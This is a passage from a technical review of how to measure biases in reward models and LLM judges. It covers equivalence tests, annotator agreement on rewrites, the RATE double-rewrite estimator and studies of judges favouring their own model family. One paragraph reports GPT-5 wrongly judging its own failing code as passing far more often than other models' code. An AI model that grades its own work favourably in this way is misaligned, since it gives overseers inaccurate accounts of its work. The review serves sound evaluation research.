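| Overall quality | 2.94 | 6.3% | 2.97 | 5.2% |

All the averages are within 0.06 of 3, the score for "equivalent". An ordinary significance test found no difference from 3 on any aspect, but this alone would be weak evidence, because a test on too few pairs can miss a real difference. Xu and colleagues therefore added an equivalence test, TOST ("two one-sided tests"), which assumes that the difference is too large to ignore and checks whether the data rule this out.

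The researcher first chooses a margin, here 0.30 points on either side of 3. One test asks whether the data rule out a true average of 2.70 or less, and the other whether they rule out 3.30 or more. For the overall quality of the length rewrites, the average is 2.94 and the standard deviation across the 250 pairs is 0.55. The standard error is therefore 0.55/√250, or about 0.035:

- Distance from the lower limit: (2.94 − 2.70)/0.035 ≈ 6.9 standard errors
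- Distance from the upper limit: (3.30 − 2.94)/0.035 ≈ 10.3 standard errors

Both need to exceed about 1.65 for significance at the 5% level, so the rewrites pass easily. With the same average and spread but only 10 pairs, the ordinary test would again find no difference but the equivalence test would fail, so TOST is the better test for a claim that nothing changed.

It supports only a claim about the average, though, and only within the margin. An average of 2.70 could arise if 15% of the ratings were 1 ("much worse") and the rest were 3. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. If 15% of the rewrites were much worse, 15% much better and the rest equivalent, the average would be exactly 3.00. Xu and colleagues report a single average for length, so readers could miss a loss in shortened answers if lengthened ones gained as much.

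The individual ratings show that some pairs did differ. For the length rewrites, about 47 of the 750 ratings (6.3%) indicated lower overall quality. These ratings concern about 16 of the 250 pairs if the three annotators always agreed on them, and about 47 if they never agreed. Some of the differences must also have been large, because the reported standard deviation is 0.55, and these figures would give only about 0.25 if the annotators had used only the ratings 2, 3 and 4.

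Xu and colleagues also print an example of every type of rewrite, so their claim of identical content is easy to test. The original answer explains where a man is if he lies on moss and looks up at trees. It says that moss and trees are "typically found in a forest" and that the answer is therefore (B). All four reworded versions change what the answer asserts:

| Version | New wording | What changed |
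|---|---|---|
| Longer | (B) would be "the most appropriate answer in this case" | The conclusion is less certain |
| Shorter | Moss and trees "are found in a forest" | "Typically" has disappeared, so the claim is more general |
| Scholarly tone | Moss and trees are "taxonomically associated" with a forest biome | A claim about biological classification replaces one about where they usually grow |
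| Negative tone | "wretched, damp moss" | The answer adds that the moss is damp |

An annotator could reasonably rate these answers as equivalent, because they reach the same conclusion and none of the changes matters much to the user. The ratings measure quality and factual consistency broadly. They are reasonable evidence that the rewrites rarely did serious damage, but they don't establish that every pair makes the same claims.

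They also don't show that the average rewrite error is zero. That error depends on the evaluator, and an LLM judge's scores may be affected by something that people ignore. Llama-3.1-8B gave the original answers an average of 5.84 out of 10, the longer versions 6.00 and the shorter ones 5.24. The drop of 0.60 for the shorter versions could reflect a bias against short answers, or it could come from missing words and changed claims that hardly affected the human ratings.

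### When annotators disagree about meaning

Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, asked annotators directly whether the meaning had survived. Their study tests models that decide whether a table or figure supports a scientific claim. A language model rewrote the claims in various styles and was told to change only their style. Four of the study's co-authors then judged 282 of the rewrites without seeing the intended style.

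| Type of rewrite | Judgments that the meaning survived |
|---|---|
| More convincing to reviewers | 74.5% |
| More cautious | 78.1% |
| One cautious word added | 84.5% |
| One decorative word added | 90.0% |

Overall, 81.8% of the judgments found the meaning unchanged. This overstates how often the more cautious rewrites kept their meaning, because the annotators didn't see the ones a program had flagged. Wu and colleagues used the program to flag any rewrite that inserted a hedge just before a number, a unit or a comparison, as when "30%" becomes "roughly 30%". It flagged 26.3% of the more cautious rewrites. If all of those count as changed, only about 58% of all the more cautious rewrites kept their meaning.

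For difficult cases, the guidelines suggested asking whether any possible evidence would support one version of the claim but not the other. If so, the meaning has changed. For example, "20% better" and "about 20% better" differ in meaning because a result of 20.4% could support only the second. Adding or removing "fantastic" in "our fantastic method" does not change the meaning under this test, because no evidence could settle whether a method is fantastic.

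The test also helps with one of the study's example rewrites, which changes the claim that a model "excelled in Writing" to the claim that it "attains peak performance on writing tasks". A chart in which the model did very well but came second would support the original but arguably not the rewrite. After the rewrite, one verification model's estimated probability that the figure supports the claim fell from 0.9 to 0.0. The study presents this drop as an effect of rewriting on the verifier, but part of it could be a correct response to a stronger claim.

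The test is hard to apply consistently. By the guidelines' own test, "consistently outperforms" and "arguably outperforms" differ in meaning, yet the guidelines treat them as the same factual claim with a different tone. A method that wins eight of ten comparisons arguably outperforms its rival, but it doesn't consistently outperform it.

Two annotators judged 109 of the rewrites, and they agreed on 78.9% of them. Whether this is good depends on how much agreement to expect by chance, and two common measures give very different answers. Both use the formula (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement):

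- **Fleiss' kappa:** 83% of the judgments found the meaning unchanged, so random judgments in these proportions would agree 0.83² + 0.17² = 72% of the time. This gives a kappa of 0.25, which is low.
- **Gwet's AC1:** this measure puts chance agreement at 2 × 0.83 × 0.17 = 28%, which gives 0.71, usually considered substantial.

Wu and colleagues favor AC1 because kappa can be low just because one answer is much more common than the other. But the reported percentages imply that, of the 109 rewrites, both annotators found no change in 79, both found a change in 7, and they disagreed on 23. Most of their agreement is therefore on rewrites where neither saw a change. Of the 30 where at least one annotator saw a change, both did in only 7.

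Much of the disagreement came from different thresholds, as it did for the lengthened sentences in the study by Chen and colleagues. The most lenient of the four annotators found a changed meaning in 4.7% of cases and the strictest in 32.7%. They judged different sets of rewrites, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, a study that relied on just one of them could have reported that anywhere from about 67% to about 95% of its rewrites preserved the meaning, depending on the annotator.

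## Can a second rewrite cancel the errors of the first?

A second rewrite can remove the effect of a rewriter's habits from the average result, as long as the rewriter has the same habits when adding the target attribute as when removing it. Reber and colleagues built Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators (RATE) on this idea and presented the method at ICML 2025. RATE compares a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, instead of with the original, to try to give both members of a pair the same off-target changes. Content checks are meant to find such changes so that the affected pairs can be thrown out.

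### The typo example

Reber and colleagues tested the method on an attribute that shouldn't affect the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did, so that anyone comparing the two groups carelessly would mistake the typos' effect on the score for an effect of the vowel.

One of these reviews began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". GPT-4o had to make it start with a consonant, and wrote "Great to see some of my favorite stars", correcting every typo along the way. When it then had to bring the vowel back, it wrote "It was great to see some of my favorite stars". The typos did not return. The table shows the reward model's scores for this review and for one that started with a consonant and had no added typos:

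| | Starts with a vowel, has typos | Starts with a consonant, no typos |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −7.6 | −5.2 |
| First rewrite | −5.6 | −5.2 |
| Second rewrite | −5.6 | −5.1 |
| Vowel effect from one rewrite | −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 | −5.2 − (−5.2) = 0 |
| Vowel effect from two rewrites | −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0 | −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1 |

With only one rewrite, typos create a 2-point difference in the first review's scores that looks like a penalty for starting with a vowel. A second rewrite leaves both versions free of typos, so the false effect disappears.

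The second review shows that a change in the facts can cancel too. The original begins "My girlfriend once brought around The Zombie Chronicles". GPT-4o needed to start with a vowel, so it wrote "An ex-girlfriend", and the second rewrite begins "My ex-girlfriend". The couple have broken up in both rewrites, so the breakup can't explain a difference between them.

### The estimators

Let R(y) be the score of answer y, leaving out the prompt for brevity. Re(y, 1) is a rewrite of y that has the target attribute, and Re(y, 0) is a rewrite that lacks it. The direction of the first rewrite depends on the original:

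| Original answer | Single-rewrite difference | Double-rewrite difference |
|---|---|---|
| Has the attribute | R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)) | R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) |
| Lacks the attribute | R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y) | R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) |

In every cell, the version without the attribute is subtracted from the version with it. The full procedure is short:

1. Label each answer in the dataset as having or lacking the attribute.
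2. Have the rewriter switch the attribute, changing nothing else.
3. Have it switch the attribute back in the result.
4. Score both rewrites and take the double-rewrite difference.
5. Average the differences separately for the two groups of answers.

The average for answers that had the attribute is an estimate of the effect on the treated (ATT), and the average for those that lacked it is an estimate of the effect on the untreated (ATU). The overall effect is the average of the two, weighted by group size. If 600 answers have lists and 400 do not, and the ATT is 0.1 and the ATU is 0.4, the overall effect is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.22.

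The estimate doesn't use the original's score, but that score is still useful as a check. If the rewrites changed only the target attribute, the second rewrite should score the same as the original. Reber and colleagues ran this check on the sentiment of chatbot answers and found that the distribution of scores had shifted, so the rewriter must have changed other things. Matching scores wouldn't rule out such changes, because the first rewrite could do damage that lowers the score and the second could add something that raises it again.

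### Why the errors cancel

The proof divides the properties of an answer into three parts. The target attribute is w. Properties that rewriting never changes, such as the topic, are z, and properties that it may change, such as spelling, are u. It then makes two assumptions:

- **Direction doesn't matter.** After a rewrite, u follows the same distribution whether the rewriter added the attribute or removed it.
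- **Errors add to the score.** The score is a sum, f(w, z) + g(u), so the value of good spelling doesn't depend on the target attribute or the topic.

Take an answer that has the attribute. Let u₀ be its changeable properties at the start, u₁ those after the first rewrite and u₂ those after the second. The true effect is f(1, z) − f(0, z), and the two differences are:

Single rewrite: [f(1, z) + g(u₀)] − [f(0, z) + g(u₁)] = true effect + g(u₀) − g(u₁)

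Double rewrite: [f(1, z) + g(u₂)] − [f(0, z) + g(u₁)] = true effect + g(u₂) − g(u₁)

Under the first assumption, g(u₁) and g(u₂) have the same average, so they cancel over many pairs. The average of g(u₀) may differ from that of g(u₁), because a person may have written the original, while a model wrote the rewrite. In the typo example, g(u₀) is 2 points lower than g(u₁), and this difference is the error of the single-rewrite estimate.

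The first assumption concerns the state of the text after a rewrite, not the amount of editing. GPT-4o corrected many typos in the first rewrite and none in the second, but both rewrites had no typos. The rewriter doesn't have to be thorough. In another review, GPT-4o corrected only the opening sentence and both times left typos such as "aMny ealry reviewers" in the rest. The original scored 0.052 and each rewrite scored 0.062, so the false effect again nearly vanished.

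Reber and colleagues stress that the two assumptions are sufficient conditions. Their theorem shows that imperfect rewrites can give a correct estimate in some situations, but not that they do so for any particular dataset.

### Tests with a known answer

In the full vowel experiment, Reber and colleagues varied the share of words with typos. As that share rose, the naive comparison and the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly negative, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

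The next test replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, whose score should depend on how positive a film review is and not on how long it is. Reber and colleagues built a series of datasets in which length and sentiment were increasingly linked. In the first, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long, and in the last, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones short. They report a sample size of 9,374, though the counts in their appendix, which exclude reviews too long for the classifier, total about 9,148.

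The naive estimate of the length effect grew as the link between length and sentiment strengthened, since it was mostly measuring sentiment. The RATE estimate stayed near zero and hardly moved. The single-rewrite estimate also stayed close to zero but drifted downward, possibly because rewriting makes a review's sentiment plainer. Shortening a long positive review would then raise its score, and lengthening a short negative one would lower it. In both cases the longer version would score lower, so length would appear to reduce the score.

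A third test used 5,148 answers to measure the effect of helpfulness on scores from the reward model ArmoRM. The true effect is unknown, but it shouldn't change as helpfulness and complexity become more correlated in the dataset. The naive estimate rose as the correlation increased. The estimates from both rewrite methods stayed fairly constant, and RATE's varied less.

These results are good evidence that RATE removes confounds already in the data, but weaker evidence that it removes confounds the rewriter creates. The typo test suits the method particularly well because GPT-4o corrects typos in both directions, as the first assumption requires. A harder test would measure the effect of length on a scorer that counts facts, since GPT-4o may add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens one.

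### Length effects in public reward models

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several leading reward models, where the true effects are unknown. The naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artifact of naive comparisons.

NCSOFT built one of the models to fix several biases in an older model, FsfairX, including its length bias. According to RATE, the new model reduced length bias by less than the naive figures suggest, partly because FsfairX had less of it to begin with. RATE also suggests that the new model may have started to penalize complexity.

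The paper's appendix also makes it possible to compare one rewrite with two. It prints eight randomly sampled answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations, with ArmoRM's scores for each version. These are the length effects they imply:

| Topic of the answer | Original | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person shooters | Short | +0.038 | +0.007 |
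| Solid-state drives | Short | +0.040 | +0.010 |
| Foil in the sun | Short | +0.017 | −0.009 |
| Communism and industry | Short | +0.022 | +0.007 |
| Baseball and cricket | Long | +0.008 | −0.007 |
| Gravity | Long | +0.002 | +0.005 |
| The website Digg | Long | +0.024 | −0.003 |
| Nuking a hurricane | Long | +0.001 | +0.005 |
| Average | | +0.019 | +0.002 |

The longer version wins all eight times with one rewrite but only five times with two, and the second rewrite reduces the average effect to about a tenth of its size. Part of the reason is that GPT-4o also tidied the text while lengthening it, as it did with the answer about shooters, whose original sentences don't start with capital letters. Eight answers are far too few to estimate the effect, but they show how much of an apparent preference for length can come from tidying.

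RATE and the naive method clearly measure different things in these models, but whether RATE's smaller effect is more accurate depends on the assumptions.

### When shortening loses facts

The first assumption is hard to meet for length, because a rewriter that shortens an answer may drop facts, and it can't restore them if it sees only the short version. The consequences depend on the answer's group and on how the rewriter lengthens answers.

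Suppose a reward model gives 0.2 points per fact and nothing for length, so the true effect of length is 0. The rewriter drops facts when shortening, and it either pads or elaborates when lengthening:

| Original | Lengthening by | Facts: original, first rewrite, second rewrite | One rewrite | Two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Padding | 6, 4, 4 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Short | Padding | 4, 4, 3 | 0 | +0.2 |
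| Long | Elaborating | 6, 4, 6 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Short | Elaborating | 4, 6, 4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

In the first row, RATE works perfectly because the lost facts are missing from both rewrites and cancel. In the second row, it does worse than a single rewrite because the loss happens in the second step and affects only the short version. If the rewriter elaborates, both methods count the value of the new facts as an effect of length, and the second rewrite does not correct this error.

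Helpfulness causes a similar problem. In one sample, a user asked for hit songs from the early 2000s, and the original answer listed five. GPT-4o made it less helpful by cutting it to "Here are some songs from the 2000s." The second rewrite was supposed to restore the helpfulness, but it only mentions songs the user "might enjoy exploring" and names none. The original scored 0.102, the first rewrite 0.059 and the second 0.068. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives a helpfulness effect of 0.043, while comparing the two rewrites gives 0.009.

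The smaller figure is hardly a correction here, because RATE is comparing two unhelpful answers. The second rewrite was supposed to be helpful but isn't. In another sample, the first rewrite reduced a summary of a conversation about anxiety treatments to "There are pills and talking." When asked to make this more helpful, GPT-4o requested more details. That reply, used as the helpful version, scored 0.007 lower than the unhelpful summary, whereas the original summary scored 0.117 higher. Checking that the second rewrite has the intended attribute would catch both failures.

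### When errors grow with each rewrite

The first assumption also implies that first and second rewrites don't differ, which could be false even if direction doesn't matter. The first rewrite often starts from a person's text, while the second always starts from a model's. Some errors also accumulate, such as the rising certainty Belem and colleagues measured and the distortion Mohamed and colleagues found in chains of translations.

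Suppose the true effect is again 0, but every rewrite makes an answer sound a little more certain and raises its score by 0.1. RATE then estimates an effect of +0.1 for answers that started with the attribute, because their second rewrite has it and their first doesn't, and −0.1 for answers that started without it, because the order is reversed. These errors cancel overall if the two groups are the same size. If 80% of the answers started with the attribute, the overall estimate is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = +0.06.

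A balanced dataset therefore offers some protection against this kind of error, but not against errors that depend on the direction of the rewrite, which push both groups the same way. It also can't help a study that starts from only one kind of answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues, who used RATE for five style features, always amplified the feature first and then rewrote the result to reduce it.

*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* gives reasons both to use a second rewrite and to distrust it. The study found that a model had difficulty reconstructing a human original from its paraphrase, but after a few rounds of paraphrasing it could reconstruct each text from the next much more easily. The largest difference is therefore between human and model text, and RATE avoids comparing the two. But successive paraphrases alternated between two groups of wordings, so that each resembled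 the one two steps back. The same happened when models repeatedly polished a text or made it more formal. The first and second rewrites may therefore differ systematically in wording, even when nobody asked for a different style.

As a control, a researcher could ask the rewriter to paraphrase each answer and then paraphrase the result, without changing any attribute either time. The difference between the average scores of the first and second paraphrases would be an estimate of how much a second pass changes the score.

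*Compared to What?* shows why such controls matter, though it studied edits to questions rather than answers. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time, compared with 14.1% when they only paraphrased one sentence. They recommend matching the paraphrase to the size of the targeted edit, because larger edits tend to change more answers. When they applied such baselines to an earlier study of medical decisions, only 5 of 120 tests still found a significant effect of the targeted edit.

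### When errors interact with the attribute

The second assumption fails if the attribute's effect on the reward depends on something else the rewriter changes. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 for a list in a tidy answer but 0.1 in a sloppy one, and all the answers in the dataset are sloppy. The true effect of lists on these answers is 0.1, but the rewriter tidies every answer, so the RATE estimate is 0.5.

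RATE then measures a real effect, but for answers that a rewriter has cleaned up rather than for the original answers. This difference matters a lot for studies of forum posts or student essays, but less for studies of model outputs, which are usually tidy already.

### Averages and single pairs

Even when both assumptions hold, the estimated effect of length is correct only on average across samples. One of the paper's complete ELI5 samples explains why people like to shake their limbs after stretching. The original scored 0.113, the longer rewrite 0.127 and the shortened second rewrite 0.138. The estimated effect of greater length is an increase of 0.013 if the longer rewrite is compared with the original, but a decrease of 0.011 if it is compared with the second rewrite.

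The two rewrites still differ in more than length. Only the longer one keeps the remains of a web link from the original. The longer one also says that the tendency to shake our limbs "is known as the stretch reflex", while the shorter one says that we shake them "due to" the reflex, which turns a name into a cause. Either difference could explain the difference in score. A benchmark that used them as a pair "differing only in length" would be wrong about that pair, however well RATE did on average.

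Rewrite errors that cancel in an average can still distort a win rate. Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 for every list, and each rewrite adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaged over enough pairs, RATE gives the correct effect of 0.1. But if the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the version with the list wins only about 56% of the time, whereas it would win every time in perfect pairs. It would be a mistake to read the 56% as a weak or inconsistent preference. Reber and colleagues write that their results extend to judges that compare two answers, but researchers who report a win rate need to account for these errors.

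A second rewrite also affects the precision of the average. Each pair now contains two rewrite errors, so the margin of error in the example with 100 pairs is about ±0.14, compared with ±0.1 for one error per pair. But the quirks of the originals no longer affect the comparison. If the originals vary a lot in spelling and layout and the rewrites don't, two rewrites can give a more precise average than one.

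### What "more helpful" means

RATE measures the effect of whatever the rewriter does in response to an instruction. Reber and colleagues point out that the instructions "more helpful" and "more helpful, providing additional relevant information" lead to different rewrites. Each instruction gives a valid estimate of the effect of its own rewrites, but the method can't determine which effect should be called "helpfulness".

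The rewriter also determines how large the change is. One film review in the paper praises the acting, calls the story a jumble and recommends the film to people interested in India. The positive second rewrite calls the story a "rich tapestry" and the film "highly recommended". RATE treats sentiment as either positive or negative, so the mildly positive original and the glowing rewrite both count as positive. The estimate for this review is therefore the effect of changing a negative review to a glowing one.

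Some texts don't have the attribute at all. For example, GPT-4o rewrote a neutral question about folding clothes to be positive, and was then told to make it negative again. It asked whether the user wanted the clothes "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues look for such cases by reading samples, and advise revising the instruction until the rewrites look right. GPT-4o also tended to answer questions instead of rewriting them, until Reber and colleagues told it not to.

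They acknowledge that this makes the quality of the rewrites a subjective judgment. The method is also limited to attributes that a rewriter can plausibly change. And it describes only the reward model, so a large effect of length doesn't show how much longer a language model's answers will become when developers train it on the reward model's scores.

### Later alternatives

Later work has often dealt with imperfect rewrites differently. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) rewrite each original answer twice in parallel, once with the attribute and once without it, and the reward model scores both versions. Each version is rewritten only once, so errors that grow with each rewrite are not a problem. If one version loses facts, the rewriter can still keep them in the other.

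In the parallel design, a rewriter told to make sure the text has a list may return the original unchanged if it already has one. The pair then consists of an original and a rewrite instead of two rewrites, so the texts may again differ in typos as well as in the list. Errors that differ between adding and removing an attribute also remain. Wang and colleagues ask for minimal edits, avoid attributes that require major changes and use rewriters from three companies, but they say that they can't guarantee a clean separation of attributes.

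Another approach is to reduce the errors in the first rewrite. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has a model judge whether the attribute applies to an answer and select the passage that shows it, then directs the edit to that passage. Its evaluation compares these edits with ordinary rewrites and with random changes on 50 pairs of answers. Two models grade each edit from 1 to 10 for how well it changes the attribute and preserves the rest. One of the graders, GPT-5-mini, is also the rewriter, so it may grade text in its own style leniently. Local edits should cause fewer off-target changes, but they work better for changing a single flattering sentence than for changing the tone of a whole answer.

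In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) vary text by steering a language model instead of giving it written instructions. They use sparse autoencoders, which split the model's internal activity into separate features, and then strengthen or weaken one feature. They find that even with this more precise control, the resulting texts still mix the target feature with other content, which biases a simple comparison, so they add a statistical correction to separate the two.

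*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains reward models on single rewrites, which it describes as imperfect approximations on the grounds that true counterfactuals are impossible to generate. Single rewrites may be good enough for training, where the aim is a better reward model rather than an exact estimate. But the reward model could still learn from unintended changes that the rewriter makes consistently. For example, if the rewriter corrects typos whenever it produces the better version of an answer, the reward model can learn to reward correct spelling.

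## Does it matter which model does the rewriting?

The choice of rewriting model can matter because many LLM judges favor text from their own model or a related one. An original answer and its rewrite differ in authorship as well as in the target attribute. If GPT-4o turns a person's paragraph into a list and a GPT judge prefers the list, the judge may be responding to the format or to GPT-4o's phrasing.

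Suppose a judge adds 0.2 to the score of any answer with a list, and 0.3 to any answer from its own family (models that share a developer and a name, such as Llama or Qwen). The originals come from outside the family:

| What the judge compares | Measured effect of a list |
|---|---|
| Original without a list, own-family rewrite with one | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 |
| Original with a list, own-family rewrite without one | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 |
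| Two rewrites by the same model, with and without a list | 0.2 |

Hiding the author's name does little to reduce a model's bias when it judges its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* compared each judge's ranking of its own medical answer with outside judges' rankings of the same answer. Hiding the names removed only about 8% of the difference.

### How much judges favor their own family

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open models judge each other's answers. No judge saw its own answers, only those of a relative. A win counted as 1 and a tie as 0.5, and the table shows the average as a percentage:

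| Family that wrote the answers | Judge from that family | Other three judges | Difference (from unrounded figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

Comparing different judges on the same family's answers avoids confusing a judge's bias toward its own family with the quality of the answers. Comparing how one judge treats its own family with how it treats the others mostly measures quality. By that measure, Qwen looks very biased (a gap of 16 points) and Yi looks fair (a gap of −0.4), but the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly.

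*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), however, made a similar comparison for three families of answers and found differences of at most 0.035 standard deviations, all consistent with chance. Its judges scored answers against rubrics, which may matter because *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found much stronger self-preference when judges compared two answers directly.

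### Better answers, recognition and predictability

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng linked models' preference for their own news summaries to their ability to recognize those summaries, and proposed that recognition causes part of the preference. But a model may also choose its own answers because they are better, so later studies focused on cases where the model's own answer is worse.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, noticed a further problem. A model that answers a question badly may also be bad at judging answers to it, regardless of who wrote them. As a control, they replaced the judge's own inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. These are some of the average probabilities of a vote for the inferior answer, with the last column calculated from their reported differences:

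| Judge and task | Judge's own answer | Another model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, CNN news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple-choice questions | 35.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple-choice questions | 62.0% | 42.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% |

GPT-4 chose other models' inferior summaries more often than its own, so the summaries that were taken as evidence of self-preference in 2024 no longer support that conclusion. On average across the experiments, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Some judges, including Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-72B, still preferred their own outputs after the control was applied.

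A judge's bias toward its own output can also be large. Pombal and colleagues asked models to judge whether code would pass tests that a program had already run. When GPT-5's own code had failed a test, GPT-5 wrongly judged that it passed 38% of the time, compared with an average of 1.9% for unrelated models' code. Part of the gap arises because strong models' mistakes are harder to spot. But on tests that both GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's code had failed, GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own code as Claude's. It may misunderstand a problem in the same way when writing the code and when judging it.

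The evidence that judges recognize their own writing is mixed. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had models answer questions about long texts and then judge their own answer against a rival's. When another model replaced two words of the judge's answer with synonyms, judges became less likely to choose their own wrong answers. The same replacements had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer, so a loss of quality is not the main reason for the change.

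However, Mistral-Small-24B improved from 26.8% to 33.5% correct in these cases even though it had identified its own answers only 8.3% of the time, so explicit recognition can hardly explain the improvement. Replacing words with synonyms also makes a text less predictable to the model that wrote it, so the results are equally consistent with a preference for predictable text.

Awuni and colleagues measured predictability directly. On average, a judge assigned about twice the probability to each token of a relative's answer as to each token of an unrelated model's answer. Including this difference in their regression reduced the effect of family by 61%. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, because something else could make a relative's text both more predictable and more appealing to the judge. Awuni and colleagues say a better test would vary predictability while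 keeping quality fixed.

Whether the cause is recognition or predictability, if a model related to the judge rewrites only one answer in a pair, that answer may gain an advantage unrelated to the target attribute.

### Restyling both answers in *Beyond the Surface*

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, tested whether self-preference shrinks when one model restyles both answers. They measured it with the DBG score, the difference between a biased judge and a "gold" judge:

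DBG = judge's win rate for its own answers − gold win rate for the same answers

The gold win rate combines the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time, and the gold rate was 54.5%. Its DBG score is therefore −2.2 points, which is no sign of self-preference. In a check on 100 pairs, the gold judges and human annotators gave similar win rates (66% and 63%) but agreed on only 74 of the pairs.

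DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote both answers in an "attractive" or a humorous style, and Chen and colleagues dropped it from the gold judges. The models in each row below judged their answers against each other's:

| Models | New style | DBG before | DBG after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B | Attractive | 3.3 and 18.7 | 1.4 and 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 and 8.4 | 1.2 and 5.9 |

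Even if the gold judges are also biased, their bias cannot explain the decrease. Their win rates for the two models always add up to 100%, so the sum of the two DBG scores depends only on the models' own verdicts. That sum fell from 22.0 to 8.6 for the Llama models and from 10.4 to 7.1 for the Qwen models.

It is less certain that style alone caused the decrease. To check whether rewriting changed the content, Chen and colleagues computed embeddings of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's answers before and after rewriting and plotted them with t-SNE, which compresses embeddings into two dimensions. The two sets of points largely overlapped, but the plot covers only one model, and embeddings can miss changes in meaning, as they did with the student essays. If DeepSeek-V3 also repaired errors in the weaker answers, it made the two answers being compared more alike in content. If the two answers were identical,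 the sum would be zero whatever the judges' biases, because neither judge could tell which answer was its own.

### Control judges in PRIMEAPE

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, compare judges with people as well as with other judges. Their benchmark has 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, with human verdicts on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. They calculate self-preference as:

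(J − H) − (C − H)

- J is how often a judge prefers answers from a related model.
- H is how often people prefer those answers.
- C is the average for six control judges from other families.

J − H measures how much more often the judge prefers the answers than people do. Subtracting C − H removes biases that LLM judges share, such as a preference for long answers. Suppose a GPT judge prefers GPT answers 65% of the time (J), while people prefer them 50% of the time (H) and the control judges 58% (C). The result is 15 − 8 = 7 percentage points.

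H appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels if every judge gives a valid verdict on the same pairs. This leaves J − C, which is essentially the comparison that Awuni and colleagues make. The human labels therefore do little to correct for any bias the control judges have against the related model.

Nine of the twelve combinations of judge and related model show self-preference of between 5.2 and 11.0 points. These are some of the results:

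| Judge | Model that wrote the answers | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-4 | +11.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | +10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | −3.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 | −7.0 |

GPT-4o-mini favors its own answers but disfavors GPT-4's, so a shared family name doesn't reliably predict the direction of the bias. The average bias was highest for overall quality (+5.7) and naturalness (+5.3) and lowest for safety (+1.7). Judges usually rate style-controlled pairs on overall quality, where authorship seems to matter most.

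### Remedies and their costs

Rewriting both answers with the same model gives them the same author. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 write both the high-confidence and low-confidence versions of each paper, so a general preference for Claude's writing can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored the high-confidence versions. If anything, that preference would help the low-confidence versions, which keep fewer of the original sentences.

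As with RATE, this method introduces a second set of rewrite errors, and its results apply to the rewriter's text, not to the originals. The advantage of shared authorship also may not cancel completely, because one version may be closer to the rewriter's usual style. For instance, if a model usually answers in lists, its lists may be more predictable to a related judge than its plain prose.

**Using several rewriters** shows whether a result depends on one of them. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) measured whether models prefer risky or cautious advice on personal dilemmas, such as whether to change careers. Grok 4.20 wrote all the risky advice and GPT 5.6 Terra wrote all the cautious advice, so an apparent preference for risk could be a preference for Grok's writing.

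Fish and colleagues had five models from different companies rewrite both pieces of advice for 50 dilemmas in their own voices. They then recalculated the scores for each of the 25 ways to combine one model's version of the risky advice with one model's version of the cautious advice. Each new set of scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.92 with the original set, which is good evidence that writing style did not determine the overall ranking.

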